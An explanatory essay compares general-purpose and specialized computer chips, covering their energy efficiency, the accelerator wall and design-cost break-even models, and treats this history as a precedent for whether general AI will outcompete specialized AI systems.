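# General-purpose and special-purpose computer chips as a precedent for general AI

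## The question and the kinds of chip

General-purpose computer chips can run any program. Special-purpose chips do one job, or a narrow family of jobs, on circuits designed for it. *The General Purpose Pendulum* (Loukides, 2022) describes some seventy years of movement from special-purpose to general-purpose computers. The earliest computers did little but break codes or calculate trajectories, and by the 2000s the personal computer had taken over the work of the typewriter, the word processor and the CD player. Loukides suspects that the movement has now reversed, because Google and Amazon have begun to design custom chips for their own data centres.

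Much of this history fits the rule of thumb that specialized chips tend to win where the job stays the same, and general chips where it keeps changing.

"Job" here means what engineers call a workload, the set of computations a machine has to do and how often it does each. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth study the economics of choosing between general-purpose and special-purpose chips. They expect that people won't get custom chips if their calculations change so quickly that demand for any one design would soon vanish.

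The rule interests people outside the chip industry because AI developers face a choice that looks similar. A general AI handles many kinds of task, including tasks it was not built for, while a specialized AI does one task or a few related ones. If breadth reduces performance in AI as it does in chips, a general AI should be worse at each task than a system of the same size that does only that task, and people with a good collection of specialized systems might be able to compete with it. Barak and Edelman describe roughly this contest in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They think the question should be whether AI could beat humans who have AI tools, rather than unaided humans, and they imagine two rival firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other staffed entirely by AI. They classify AI systems by how far ahead they plan, though, rather than by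 how many things they can do. Their reason for optimism is that extra intelligence helps less and less as plans stretch further into an unpredictable future. A loss of performance from breadth would be a separate reason, and the history of chips is one place to look for evidence of it.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. Shapira (2023), in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, points out that 1970s video games such as *Breakout* ran on logic circuits built for a single game, and that general-purpose chips then replaced such circuits almost everywhere, even in microwave ovens and electric toothbrushes. He expects general AI to replace narrow AI systems in the same way. In his view, anyone who looked only at special-purpose circuits in 1976 would have missed the coming shift to general-purpose chips.

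### One photograph on four chips

Four kinds of chip matter most here, and they range roughly from flexible to fixed. Sharpening a photo of eight million pixels shows how they differ. A common method is to make a blurred copy, subtract it from the original so that mostly the edges remain, and add some of those edges back. Each new pixel depends only on a small patch of neighbours, and the same arithmetic repeats for every pixel.

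A CPU, or central processing unit, does this by following a list of instructions. It fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out, and fetches the next. To process a picture, it loads a pixel, loads its neighbour, adds the two, stores the result, and moves to the next pixel. Real CPUs overlap many of these steps but follow the same basic scheme. Only the program has to change for the same chip to open an email or calculate a tax return.

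A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has many simple processors working side by side. According to Thompson and Spanuth, a typical GPU runs at about a third of a CPU's clock speed but does around a hundred times as many calculations in each tick, or roughly thirty times as many per second if every processor has work to do. Filtering the photograph keeps the processors busy because no pixel has to wait for the result of another. A job in which each step depends on the one before would leave most of the GPU idle, and a CPU would finish it sooner. GPUs are also programmable, so a new filter needs only new code.

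An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a grid of small hardware blocks whose connections the user can reset after the chip has left the factory. To sharpen an image, the engineer wires up one circuit that blurs, another that subtracts and another that adds, and the pixels stream through them as on an assembly line, with no list of instructions. *Programming Heterogeneous Systems from an Image Processing DSL* (2016) tested a very similar job, turning camera data into a picture and then sharpening it, on a chip that contains an FPGA and on the CPU cores and GPU of another chip. On a CPU or a GPU, the time for a chain of steps is the sum of the times for its parts. On the FPGA all the steps run at once on different pixels, so its advantage grew as the chain got longer. *Comparing Energy Efficiency of CPU, GPU and FPGA Implementations for Vision Kernels* (2019) found the same pattern for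 energy: the FPGA used the least per frame in all four multi-step image jobs, and its lead over the GPU grew with the complexity of the job. Both comparisons used image processing, which suits an FPGA about as well as any work does, so they don't show how an FPGA would handle a spreadsheet.

An engineer changes what an FPGA does by loading a new wiring plan. This takes more skill than ordinary programming but doesn't require a new chip, so *FPGA vs CPU vs GPU vs Microcontroller* recommends FPGAs for fields where technical standards are still changing, such as wireless communications and digital television.

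An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, contains only the blocks that its application needs, and the manufacturer fixes its circuits permanently in silicon. If next year's cameras need a different sharpening method, a company with an ASIC built for the old method has to design a new chip. *HWTool* (2021), which presents a tool for turning image-processing code into hardware, cites earlier work in which FPGAs or ASICs improved the energy efficiency of image processing 500-fold over CPUs. That figure is what custom hardware can reach, and it covers two rather different kinds of chip, so it is a better guide to the scale of the possible gain than to the performance of any particular product. The same paper describes custom hardware as out of reach for most researchers and many companies because it costs too much and takes too long to design.

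The line between special-purpose and general-purpose chips is not sharp, because an ASIC may contain a CPU as one of its blocks. This probably explains part of a disagreement over household goods. TechTarget, a technology news publisher, lists coffee makers and bedside alarm clocks among the typical products that use ASICs, while Shapira says that nearly every such device contains a chip able to run any program. A chip custom-made for a coffee maker, with a small built-in processor running a timer program, would fit both descriptions. Neither source gives chip counts, so it is unclear how often this happens.

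GPUs are also hard to classify because they are more specialized than CPUs but more general than ASICs. Loukides notes that they are much less specialized than the vector processors that came before them. *Why AI Chips Matter*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, counts GPUs, FPGAs and some ASICs as "AI chips". CSET's *AI Chips* applies the label to chips that achieve high speed and efficiency on AI calculations at the expense of other calculations. Engineers use the looser term "accelerator" for any specialized processor that takes over part of the work from a CPU.

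### ENIAC and the stored program

The CPU is at the flexible end because of an idea from the 1940s. ENIAC, which John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert designed at the University of Pennsylvania and their team completed in 1945, was the first programmable, electronic, general-purpose digital computer. In theory it could do any calculation, but it mostly computed range tables for artillery. Its program was its wiring, so according to Thompson and Spanuth, even a slightly different calculation required someone to rewire the machine by hand.

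John von Neumann's 1945 draft for a successor to ENIAC put the instructions in the computer's memory, in the same form as the numbers they work on. One slot might hold the number 7, another the number 5, and a third a code that means "add the contents of those two slots". A control unit reads the codes in order and an arithmetic unit carries them out. To give the machine a new job, the operator writes new contents into memory instead of moving cables. Adele Goldstine later helped convert ENIAC itself into a machine of this kind, with a repertoire of fifty stored instructions. By 1949 the University of Cambridge was running a stored-program computer, EDSAC, as a service for its researchers, which would have been hard to do with a machine that needed rewiring between users.

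Nearly all general-purpose processors still work this way. They must fetch and interpret an instruction for every small operation, which is extra work that a circuit wired for one job avoids.

### Two meanings of "general"

The stored program gives a computer a property called universality. Any computing device follows rules that can be written down. A universal computer takes such a description as data and works out, step by step, what the device would do. For example, a calculator app describes a calculator, and a phone imitates the calculator by following that description. With enough time and memory, a universal computer can imitate any other computer, including ones nobody has built yet. The technical term is "Turing-complete", after the mathematician Alan Turing.

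A general-purpose computer can be made from very simple parts. Barak and Edelman describe universality as a threshold above which all kinds of computing device can compute the same things, while those below it differ in what they can compute. Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell stores almost nothing and reacts only to its immediate neighbours. With enough cells and the right rules, the grid can simulate a machine of any complexity. Past the threshold, the system is limited by its total resources and no longer by the simplicity of its parts.

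Machines that are equal in this sense can still differ in speed and energy use. Shapira mentions that people can get the game *Doom* to run inside other modern video games, by a tedious process with a "large constant-factor overhead", meaning that each step of the imitated machine takes the imitator many steps. A constant factor hardly matters when proving a theorem, but it can matter a great deal to someone using a phone. If we take the 500-fold figure for image processing at face value, a battery that could run a custom filter circuit for ten hours would run a CPU doing the same filtering for 72 seconds.

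"General" has two meanings. It can mean that a machine is able to compute a thing at all, given unlimited time and memory, or that it can compute many different things cheaply. Ordinary CPUs have long been general in the first sense, and competition from other chips won't change that. Chips compete on cost. Thompson and Spanuth say that the "decline" in their title is economic, and that computers will not "forget" how to do some calculations. Users with suitable work leave the common platform because custom hardware does that work for less.

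The same ambiguity runs through arguments about minds. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) claims that human intelligence is specialized and only feels general to us. It reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, since it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. It argues that even if this were so, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could do with unlimited resources, while the paper is describing what it can do with limited ones.

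Shapira's argument meets the difficulty in its central definition. He calls an AI "goal-complete" if it can take any goal and act so as to *effectively* steer the future toward it, just as a universal computer can take any program. A commenter asked about an AI that tries random actions until it happens to reach its goal, since it accepts every goal and eventually succeeds. Shapira replied that a system that steers so slowly or weakly is a degenerate case of the concept. This seems right, but it means that the definition depends mostly on the word "effectively", and so on how much time and other resources the AI needs. The mathematics of universality shows that one machine can in principle do the work of all the others, but it leaves open whether one AI would beat a set of specialists given the same resources, which is a question about the second meaning.

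### Efficiency, design cost and time

If the contest is over cost, three quantities go a long way toward deciding it.

One is the efficiency gain, meaning how much less time, energy or money the specialized device needs for the same work. It varies enormously with the work, and some jobs offer almost none. An expert told Thompson and Spanuth that a special processor for databases would clearly have been useful for decades, but that database calculations suit specialized hardware badly. The gain also has to be worth having. Shapira is probably right that many electric toothbrushes run a program on a cheap general chip, even though a toothbrush always does the same thing and the rule of thumb would therefore predict a custom circuit. It needs so little computing that even a hundredfold saving would go unnoticed. A computer engineer commenting on his post adds that such chips can take unnecessary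 steps because logic gates are cheap and reliable. Bitcoin miners, by contrast, do almost nothing but compute, and Shapira concedes that people use ASICs for mining to save money.

The gain from a special-purpose chip has to be weighed against its design cost, the one-off expense of creating the chip before the first unit is sold. According to student notes on a Stanford lecture, fabricating an ASIC costs more than $10 million, after the work of developing and debugging the design. Loukides repeats an industry joke that the first chip costs ten billion dollars and every later one costs a penny. A company that needs millions of identical chips can spread the design cost thinly across them, but a laboratory that needs twelve can't, however large the gain on each.

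The choice between general and specialized chips also depends on how workload lifetime compares with retooling time. Workload lifetime is how long a job stays similar enough for a chip designed for it to remain useful. Retooling time is how long it takes to produce a new specialized device once the job has changed. Suppose, for illustration, that a new chip takes two years from first sketch to delivery. If the job stays the same for five years, the chip has three years to earn back its design cost. If the job changes every eighteen months, the chip arrives after its intended work has gone, however efficient it is. If retooling takes two weeks instead, as it might when someone rewires an FPGA rather than manufacturing an ASIC, specialized hardware becomes reasonable even for the job that changes every eighteen months. A changing workload therefore favours general chips only when it changes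 faster than specialized hardware can be retooled.

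## Why specialized circuits use less energy

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and a phone or a server can get rid of only so much. The main chip in a phone has to stay near 1 watt, and a server processor near 100. Power is energy per operation multiplied by operations per second, so a chip at its power limit can compute faster only by using less energy per operation. For decades, each generation of smaller transistors ran at a lower voltage, which reduced the energy per operation almost automatically. Horowitz (2014), in *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)*, argued that the end of this trend had made power the main limit on computing performance, ahead of the number of transistors, and that further progress would need new specialized computing engines.

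### Where the energy of an addition goes

To add two numbers, a CPU first fetches the instruction from the instruction cache, a small memory on the chip. It decodes the instruction to work out which operation to do and where the numbers are. It reads the numbers from its registers, a few dozen storage slots beside the arithmetic circuits, and passes them to an adder. The adder produces the sum, and the CPU writes it to a register. A fast CPU also has scheduling circuits, which look ahead in the program, start later instructions early if their inputs are ready, and predict which way the program will go at each branch. When a prediction is wrong, the energy used to act on it is wasted.

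In one simple processor without such scheduling, fetching an instruction from the cache takes 107 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), carrying it through the processor's five stages takes another 12, and the arithmetic operation takes 10. Some instructions only do housekeeping, so the processor has to fetch 1.7 instructions for every useful one. As a result, it uses about 200 picojoules handling instructions for every 10 it uses on arithmetic. Supplying the data takes additional energy, about half of it in the data cache and 41 percent in the registers.

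The gap is wider in faster CPUs. The ARM Cortex-A15 uses over 250 picojoules for an instruction that adds two 32-bit whole numbers, while an adder built from the same generation of transistors uses 0.063 picojoules, about 4,000 times less. With 1 watt, the processor could do about 4 billion additions a second and the adders alone could do about 16 trillion, if nothing else on the chip used power.

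Course slides from the University of Pennsylvania give a round figure of 100 times as much energy for a processor instruction as for the arithmetic itself. The ratios vary this much because they depend on the operation and on how complex the CPU is. Floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large, very small and fractional numbers, takes about ten times the energy of arithmetic on small whole numbers, so the same overhead is smaller relative to the arithmetic.

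### What a specialized circuit removes and adds

A circuit built for one job is wired to send each result to where the next step uses it, so it doesn't need an instruction cache, decoding or scheduling.

A specialized circuit can also use numbers with fewer bits. A CPU typically adds 32 or 64 bits at a time, even if the program is adding two pixel values that fit in 8. The specialized circuit can have an adder of exactly the right width. The energy saving is larger for multiplication, because the work grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, as in long multiplication on paper.

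Moving data farther also uses more energy, because sending a bit means charging the wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. Large memories have long wires, so reading from them uses more energy. According to the Pennsylvania slides, a register read uses 2 times the energy of an arithmetic operation, and a read from RAM (a larger on-chip memory) uses 10 times. Accessing memory off the chip uses about a hundred times as much energy as accessing a small memory on it. Designers of specialized chips therefore put small memories next to the circuits that use them and arrange the work so that most data travels only a short distance.

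Darwin, an accelerator for comparing long stretches of DNA, combines all of these savings. To line up two sequences, a program fills in a large table with one cell for each pair of positions, computing each cell's score from three neighboring cells. A CPU needs about 37 clock cycles and 81,000 picojoules per cell. Darwin needs one cycle and 3.1 picojoules, or 26,000 times less energy, even though its transistors are three generations older than the CPU's. The CPU figure appears to be for a program that fills in one cell at a time, so software that used modern CPUs' instructions for processing several numbers at once would narrow the gap.

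Computing the score uses only 0.3 of Darwin's 3.1 picojoules. The rest is used to store a 4-bit record of which neighbour the score came from, which the chip needs later to reconstruct the best alignment. When arithmetic takes so little energy, memory accounts for most of the total, and in this part of Darwin it also takes up about 80 percent of the area.

Darwin is fast mainly because it works on many cells at once. Cells on the same diagonal of the table don't depend on each other, so the chip can fill them in together, and it can also work on many separate alignments at the same time. It has 4,096 small processing units, which are busy 98.5 percent of the time. Each has its own memory for the 4-bit notes, because units sharing one memory would spend most of their time waiting for it. This parallelism multiplies the speed by about 4,000. Combined with the 37-fold gain from doing each cell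 in one cycle, the total speedup is about 150,000. Parallel units mostly add speed instead of saving energy, but a chip with a fixed power limit can run thousands of them only if each one uses very little power.

### Turning a processor into a video encoder

Darwin's designers started from the task, whereas another group of engineers started from a general-purpose chip and customized it step by step to compress high-definition video in the H.264 format. This let them measure how much each kind of change helped. Their starting design had four simple processors side by side and used 500 times as much energy per frame as an ASIC for the same task.

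A video encoder saves space largely by reusing the previous frame. It divides the picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, searches the previous frame for the closest match to each block, and records the match's position and any remaining differences. Finding and refining these matches took about 92 percent of the energy in the starting design.

Fetching instructions explained only a small part of the gap, since eliminating it would have improved efficiency by less than a third. Even eliminating everything except the arithmetic units would have cut the energy only 20-fold, far short of the 500-fold gap. The arithmetic itself was wasteful, probably because the processors used wide circuits for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers and spent many operations calculating the next pixel's memory address.

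The engineers first added features that any general-purpose chip might have. A single instruction could act on 8 to 18 pieces of data, two or three operations could run at the same time, and new instructions merged common short sequences into one. These changes cut energy use about tenfold, but the design still used 50 times as much energy as the ASIC. About 90 percent of that energy went to overhead, because adding small numbers takes so little energy that even a dozen additions use less than the instruction that triggers them.

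The engineers then built units for this job. Comparing one block with one candidate match means adding up the differences between 256 pairs of pixels, and the new unit processed all 256 pairs in one clock cycle. Ordinary registers couldn't supply pixels that fast, so the engineers added special storage that could shift the whole image by one row or column in a single cycle, ready for the next candidate. The processor still fetched instructions, but each one now started hundreds of operations. With similar units for the other steps, the energy fell to about 1/160 of its starting level. The final design matched the ASIC's speed in a comparable area and used no more than three times its energy.

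Most of the 500-fold energy gap came from hardware that didn't fit the job, while keeping a programmable processor in control increased energy use by a factor of about three. The finished chip could still run any program, but it was energy-efficient only at compressing video. Each step of the encoder had needed two or three custom units, which took a thorough understanding of that step to design and would be of little use to other programs.

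### Which jobs gain and which don't

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* lists four properties that make a job well suited to specialized hardware. Much of the work can run in parallel. The computations are stable and arrive at regular intervals, so a designer can plan the flow of data in advance. The job needs few memory accesses per calculation, which engineers call locality. It can also tolerate numbers with fewer significant digits.

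The energy saved by a specialized circuit depends on the job. If the work can't be done in parallel, thousands of units sit idle. If the work is irregular, the chip needs the scheduling circuits that specialization would otherwise remove. A job that mostly waits for a large memory uses nearly as much energy on an ASIC as on a CPU, because both have to read the same data over the same long wires. High-precision arithmetic uses a lot of energy on any chip, so removing the overhead saves a smaller share of the total.

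Video compression and DNA alignment score well on all four. Databases, which an expert interviewed by Thompson and Spanuth considered a poor fit, probably fail on several. Looking up one customer's record may mean going through two indexes before reaching the record, and the computer doesn't know each address until the previous read has finished. A single search therefore has little that can be done in parallel, and it involves hardly any arithmetic between memory accesses. An account balance also has to be exact to the last digit. GPUs have a milder form of the same weakness. They can move 5 to 10 times as much data at once as a CPU, but the first of it takes at least 6 times as many clock cycles to arrive, so they do well only when they can request data in advance.

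Most real jobs have some parts that suit specialized hardware and some that don't. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction p of the running time becomes s times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole job runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds, and an accelerator speeds up 80 of those seconds by a factor of 100. Those 80 seconds shrink to 0.8 and the other 20 are unchanged, so the job takes 20.8 seconds, which is about 4.8 times faster. An infinitely fast accelerator would make the job only 5 times faster.

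The same arithmetic applies to energy, and it limited the savings in the video encoder. The encoder's last step packs the results into a compact code, and almost none of this work can be done in parallel because each symbol depends on the ones before it. The step initially used only 1.7 percent of the energy, but leaving it unchanged would have limited the total saving to 59-fold even if every other step had used no energy. Once the engineers had built custom units for the other steps, this one dominated the encoder's energy use, so they had to design special hardware for it too, which cut its energy 8-fold.

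Changing the method can sometimes get around Amdahl's law. Older software for DNA alignment spends most of its time on a quick filter that discards unlikely matches, because aligning them properly is slow on a CPU. The filter depends on reading a large memory, so specialized hardware for the old method would have been only 4 to 5 times faster overall. Darwin's filter does 200 times less work and lets 560 times as many candidates through to the alignment stage, where each one takes almost no time on the specialized hardware. The new method is more than 200 times faster and at least as good at finding matches, but it would be wasteful on a CPU. Comparing two chips on a fixed program can therefore understate what specialization offers, because a program written for a CPU already avoids whatever CPUs do badly.

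### The accelerator wall

Specialized chips have improved greatly, but part of that improvement came from better transistors, which benefit all chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to separate this part from the gains due to specialization. They used datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate a chip's potential from its physical properties alone, such as the size and number of its transistors and its power limit. They then divided the actual improvement from one chip to another by the improvement in this physical potential. If a new chip is 8 times faster than an old one and its transistors account for a factor of 4, they call the remaining factor of 2 the chip specialization return. It covers better circuit designs, algorithms and programming tools.

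They applied this to four jobs and projected how much further each could improve with 5-nanometre transistors, which they assumed would be the last generation.

| Job and type of chip | Total gain in speed | Part due to specialization | Projected further gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, ASICs (per unit of chip area) | 510× | 1.7× | 2–20× |
| Video decoding, ASICs | 64× | below 1× for the fastest chips | 3–130× |
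| Game graphics, GPUs | about 16× | 1.0–1.6× | 1.4–2.5× |
| Image recognition with neural networks, FPGAs | up to 24× | up to 6× | 2.1–3.4× |

Better transistors account for nearly all the progress in the first three jobs. The fastest video decoders made slightly worse use of their transistors than the 2006 baseline chip. Neural networks are the exception, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff think is because the field was young and researchers were still finding better algorithms for the same FPGAs.

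The table compares specialized chips with earlier specialized chips, so it doesn't show that specialization adds little over a CPU. In Bitcoin mining, the weakest ASIC did roughly 1,000 times as much work per unit of area as the CPU in the comparison, and the best ASICs did about 600 times as much as the weakest, or about 600,000 times as much as the CPU. Most of the return from specialization came when miners switched to a new type of chip, and it hardly grew after each switch.

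There are only so many ways to arrange a fixed computation on a fixed number of transistors, so once designers have found a nearly optimal arrangement, they can't repeat the gain. In a post for the blog Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff call this a paradox of accelerators. The stable, well-understood, highly parallel jobs that are worth building special chips for are also the ones where designers run out of improvements soonest. When transistors stop improving too, such chips hit the "accelerator wall". On this account, specialization gives a chip a large, one-time advantage over a general one. If both kinds of chip then get the same new transistors, there is no particular reason for the gap to keep widening.

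The projections depend on how far transistors can shrink, and manufacturers have already moved past 5 nanometres to 3. The projected ranges are very wide for some jobs, especially video decoding, because they depend on whether speed rises in proportion to a chip's physical potential or only with its logarithm. The study's division of past gains between transistors and design is firmer, although it relies on estimated transistor counts for chips whose makers didn't publish them.

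*Defying Moore*, a later article on chips for deep learning (the training of large neural networks, which underlies most current AI), criticizes the study for not treating that field concretely. It uses an extended form of Amdahl's law that divides a job into parts limited by arithmetic, by the rate at which memory delivers data, and by delays. Moving from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre transistors would make the arithmetic part 14.5 times faster, but a typical language model would run only about 2.9 times faster, because smaller transistors don't speed up the delivery of data from external memory. In the article's simulations, a specialized 12-nanometre design outperforms a 7-nanometre GPU and, by a small margin, a 5-nanometre one.

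This is evidence that good design can substitute for newer transistors in deep learning, but it comes from a simulation, not a manufactured chip. The comparison is also with GPUs, which have features that deep learning doesn't need, such as very high-precision arithmetic, so a specialized design could still save energy by removing them. The result is more consistent with the accelerator wall than the article's criticism suggests, since neural networks were the one job where Fuchs and Wentzlaff found the return from specialization still rising. They expected it to level off as the field matured. *Defying Moore* accepts that its findings could change if workloads change substantially.

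## When a custom chip repays its design cost

A specialized circuit has an upfront design cost, which includes engineers' salaries, design software, licences for ready-made circuit blocks, and a set of masks, the stencils a factory uses to print the circuit onto silicon.

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of designing a chip in 2018 at about $80 million with leading-edge transistors and about $30 million with older ones. A design cost of $30 million adds $30,000 to the cost of each chip if 1,000 are made, $300 if 100,000 are made, and $30 if a million are made. They estimate that Intel spends only about $50 to make one more processor, so design accounts for nearly all the cost of a chip that sells in the thousands. The lower design cost is one reason to choose older transistors. In *Moonwalk*, Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues argue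 that design cost decides whether a custom chip for a data centre is feasible, and that such chips "will use old silicon".

More recent estimates are higher, and they vary. Industry sources in NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design Team For Claude, Hire Engineers*, from August 2026, put the cost of designing an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated $725 million for a fairly large chip with 2-nanometre transistors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, that includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, which means checking the design for errors. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* adds that the estimate is for a company with no earlier designs to reuse.

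Others think such figures are much too high. IBS had earlier estimated $542 million for a 5-nanometre chip, but Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* argues that only two or three such chips would be in production if this were true. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* that it has worked with several startups that built 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software. These figures cover chips of different sizes and count different expenses, so they don't establish a single price. Tens of millions of dollars seems realistic for a modest chip, and hundreds of millions for a large AI chip.

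### A fixed chip against a series of improving ones

Thompson and Spanuth compare two ways of spending the same money. The buyer can get one specialized chip, which is fast from the start but never gets faster, or a cheaper general chip now, a better one four years later, and so on until the money runs out. The better choice is whichever does more computing in total.

Let s be the specialized chip's speed relative to today's general chip, N its design cost, V the number of chips made, and k the cost of manufacturing one chip of either kind. A specialized chip then costs k + N/V. Thompson and Spanuth assume that a general chip costs 2k, because Intel's fixed costs are about as large as its manufacturing costs. If each general chip lasts m years, the price of one specialized chip buys general chips for

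T = m × (k + N/V) / 2k years.

General chips improve by a fraction g each year. The specialized chip is the better buy if

s ≥ ((1 + g)ᵀ − 1) / (T × ln(1 + g)).

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general chips over the T years, relative to the first of them.

If a specialized chip costs $30 million to design and $50 to make, each one costs $350 in a run of 100,000. The same money buys three and a half general chips at $100 each, enough for 14 years if each is used for four. If general chips improve by 48 percent a year, the specialized chip must be at least 44 times as fast as the first general chip to match their average speed over that time. If they improve by 8 percent a year, it only has to be 1.8 times as fast.

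The table gives the volumes at which Thompson and Spanuth found that specialization breaks even. The formula for T gives the years of use.

| Speedup from specialization | Chips needed at 48% a year | Years of use | Chips needed at 8% a year | Years of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 16 | 15,000 | 82 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 9 | 27,000 | 46 |
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 17 |

These volumes depend on the ratio of design cost to manufacturing cost. If design cost $500 million and each chip still cost $50 to make, they would be about 17 times higher. If design cost $500 million but the custom chip and its general rival each cost $5,000 to make, they would be a sixth of those in the table. Expensive chips can therefore repay a very large design cost at lower volumes than cheap ones can.

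The model's weak point is the years of use. Nobody will run a chip for 82 years, and the formula values a calculation done in the eighty-second year as much as one done today. The periods are long because the model assumes that the buyer uses one general chip at a time. Many buyers have enough parallel work to use dozens at once, so they can compare prices instead. At the model's costs, if both kinds of chip last equally long, a chip 100 times as fast would pay for itself at about 3,000 units, whatever the rate of improvement. The rate matters mostly when the speed gain is small or the volume is low, because the specialized chip must then be used for a long time to earn back its design cost.

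### Why general chips stopped catching up

A custom chip that starts out twice as fast as general-purpose chips loses its lead in less than two years if they improve by 48 percent a year, and in nine years if they improve by 8 percent. A custom chip that starts out 100 times as fast keeps its lead for about twelve years at the faster rate and sixty at the slower one. Around 2000, when general-purpose chips were improving at the faster rate, a small advantage from specialization was therefore worth little, because a buyer could get the same speed by waiting.

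Thompson and Spanuth use electric motors to show what happens when a technology doesn't improve quickly. In the 1910s, when a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, Hamilton-Beach sold a home motor for $11.50 that could drive several appliances. If motors had improved as quickly as processors, one design might have become powerful enough for a blender and cheap enough for a fan. Household motors improved more slowly than that, and they became specialized.

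Processors improved so quickly largely because of Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and his colleagues described in 1974. The power a transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), the square of the voltage, and the number of times it switches per second. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, to 0.7 of the old value, capacitance also falls to 0.7, the square of the voltage falls to about 0.5, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. It then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast, without giving off more heat.

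This ended around 2004 or 2005. Transistors leak some current even when off, and lowering the voltage at which they switch on makes the leakage rise steeply, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage with each generation. If the voltage stays the same in the example above, each smaller transistor uses as much power as the old one in half the space, so the chip produces twice as much heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but could no longer keep increasing their speed. On SPECint, a standard test of processor speed, annual improvement fell from 52 percent in 1985–2005 to 22 percent afterwards.

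The model's 48 and 8 percent come from a different measure, a quality-adjusted US government price index. It shows performance per dollar improving by 48 percent a year in 2000–2004, 29 percent in 2004–2008 and 8 percent in 2008–2013. Thompson and Spanuth acknowledge that economists dispute how to calculate this index, and their result is sensitive to the rate used. Putting the 22 percent from SPECint into their formula raises the break-even volume for a twofold speedup from 81,000 chips to about 280,000. That is still far below a million, so the fall in break-even volume is more certain than its size.

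### How long the job has to last

Thompson and Spanuth point out that demand for a chip can add up over many years as well as many users. Their equations set no limit on the number of years, so the model assumes that the job will still exist after all that time.

A simple formula, offered here as an illustration and not taken from a published model, makes the effect visible. Suppose a company spends C dollars a month running a job on general chips. A specialized chip would do the job for C/s, including the cost of making and running it. The chip costs N to design and takes d months to arrive, and the job stays the same for L months from the day design work begins. The company can collect savings only during the L − d months after the chip arrives, so the chip pays if

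C(1 − 1/s)(L − d) > N.

With C = $2 million, N = $30 million and d = 18 months, a tenfold gain saves $1.8 million a month. The company needs almost 17 months of savings to recover N, so the job has to last about 35 months. A hundredfold gain reduces this only to about 33 months, and even an infinitely fast chip would need about 33, because the company can't save more than the $2 million a month it was spending. Speed matters much more when the gain is small. A twofold gain requires a job that lasts 48 months, and a 1.5-fold gain requires 63.

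Once a custom chip offers a modest speedup, whether it repays its design cost depends mainly on how long the job lasts. Finishing the design six months earlier shortens the required lifetime by six months, far more than raising the speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold does. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years as the usual time from concept to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. The first chips take about six more months, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*, and if they don't work, the company has to repeat the tape-out, which costs tens of millions of dollars. OpenAI claims it took its Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly by using its own AI models for some of the work. If other companies can do the same, specialized chips will suit jobs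 that now change too quickly for them.

A custom chip also repays its design cost sooner when a company spends more on the job. A company that spends $100 million a month on general chips and halves that bill with a custom chip would recover a $500 million design cost in ten months.

Companies also have to guess L in advance. In the $2 million example, suppose the job will either stay the same for five years or change before the chip arrives. With a tenfold gain, the company earns about $46 million after design costs in the first case and loses $30 million in the second. It comes out ahead on average only if the chance of five stable years is above 40 percent.

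*Extreme Datacenter Specialization* (2018) gives a rule of thumb for this decision, the "two-for-two rule", for custom chips in data centres. According to the summary in AcaWiki's *ASIC Clouds*, a custom chip is likely to save money if a year of running the job on existing hardware costs at least twice the design cost, and if the chip at least halves the cost of the computation. A job that only just meets both conditions repays the design cost in one year of use, so the rule assumes that the job will last for the design time plus a year. The $2 million example fails the rule because $24 million a year is less than even the $30 million design cost, but the chip would still save money if the job lasted three years.

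*Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of AI hardware, likewise ties the viability of custom chips to stable workloads and high volume. How long an application lasts can also determine which chip has the smaller carbon footprint. *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (2026) modelled GPUs that each serve a few applications and compared them with FPGAs, which engineers can reconfigure for new ones. When each GPU served two applications, it had the smaller footprint if an application lasted longer than about 0.6 years. Below that, the FPGA did.

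### What the calculations leave out

Software can cost more than the chip. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting code for a specialized chip costs $11 per line. Rewriting a program of 100,000 lines would add about $1 million, which hardly changes the decision, but rewriting Microsoft Office, with about 45 million lines, would add about $500 million. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed a specialized processor called Cell, which went into the PlayStation 3 in 2006. IBM discontinued the line three years later, partly because it was so hard to program. A company that has moved its software to a specialized chip also has to pay to rewrite it again if it switches to another chip. If the specialized chip can't handle every part of a job, its owner also has to pay to keep general chips for the rest.

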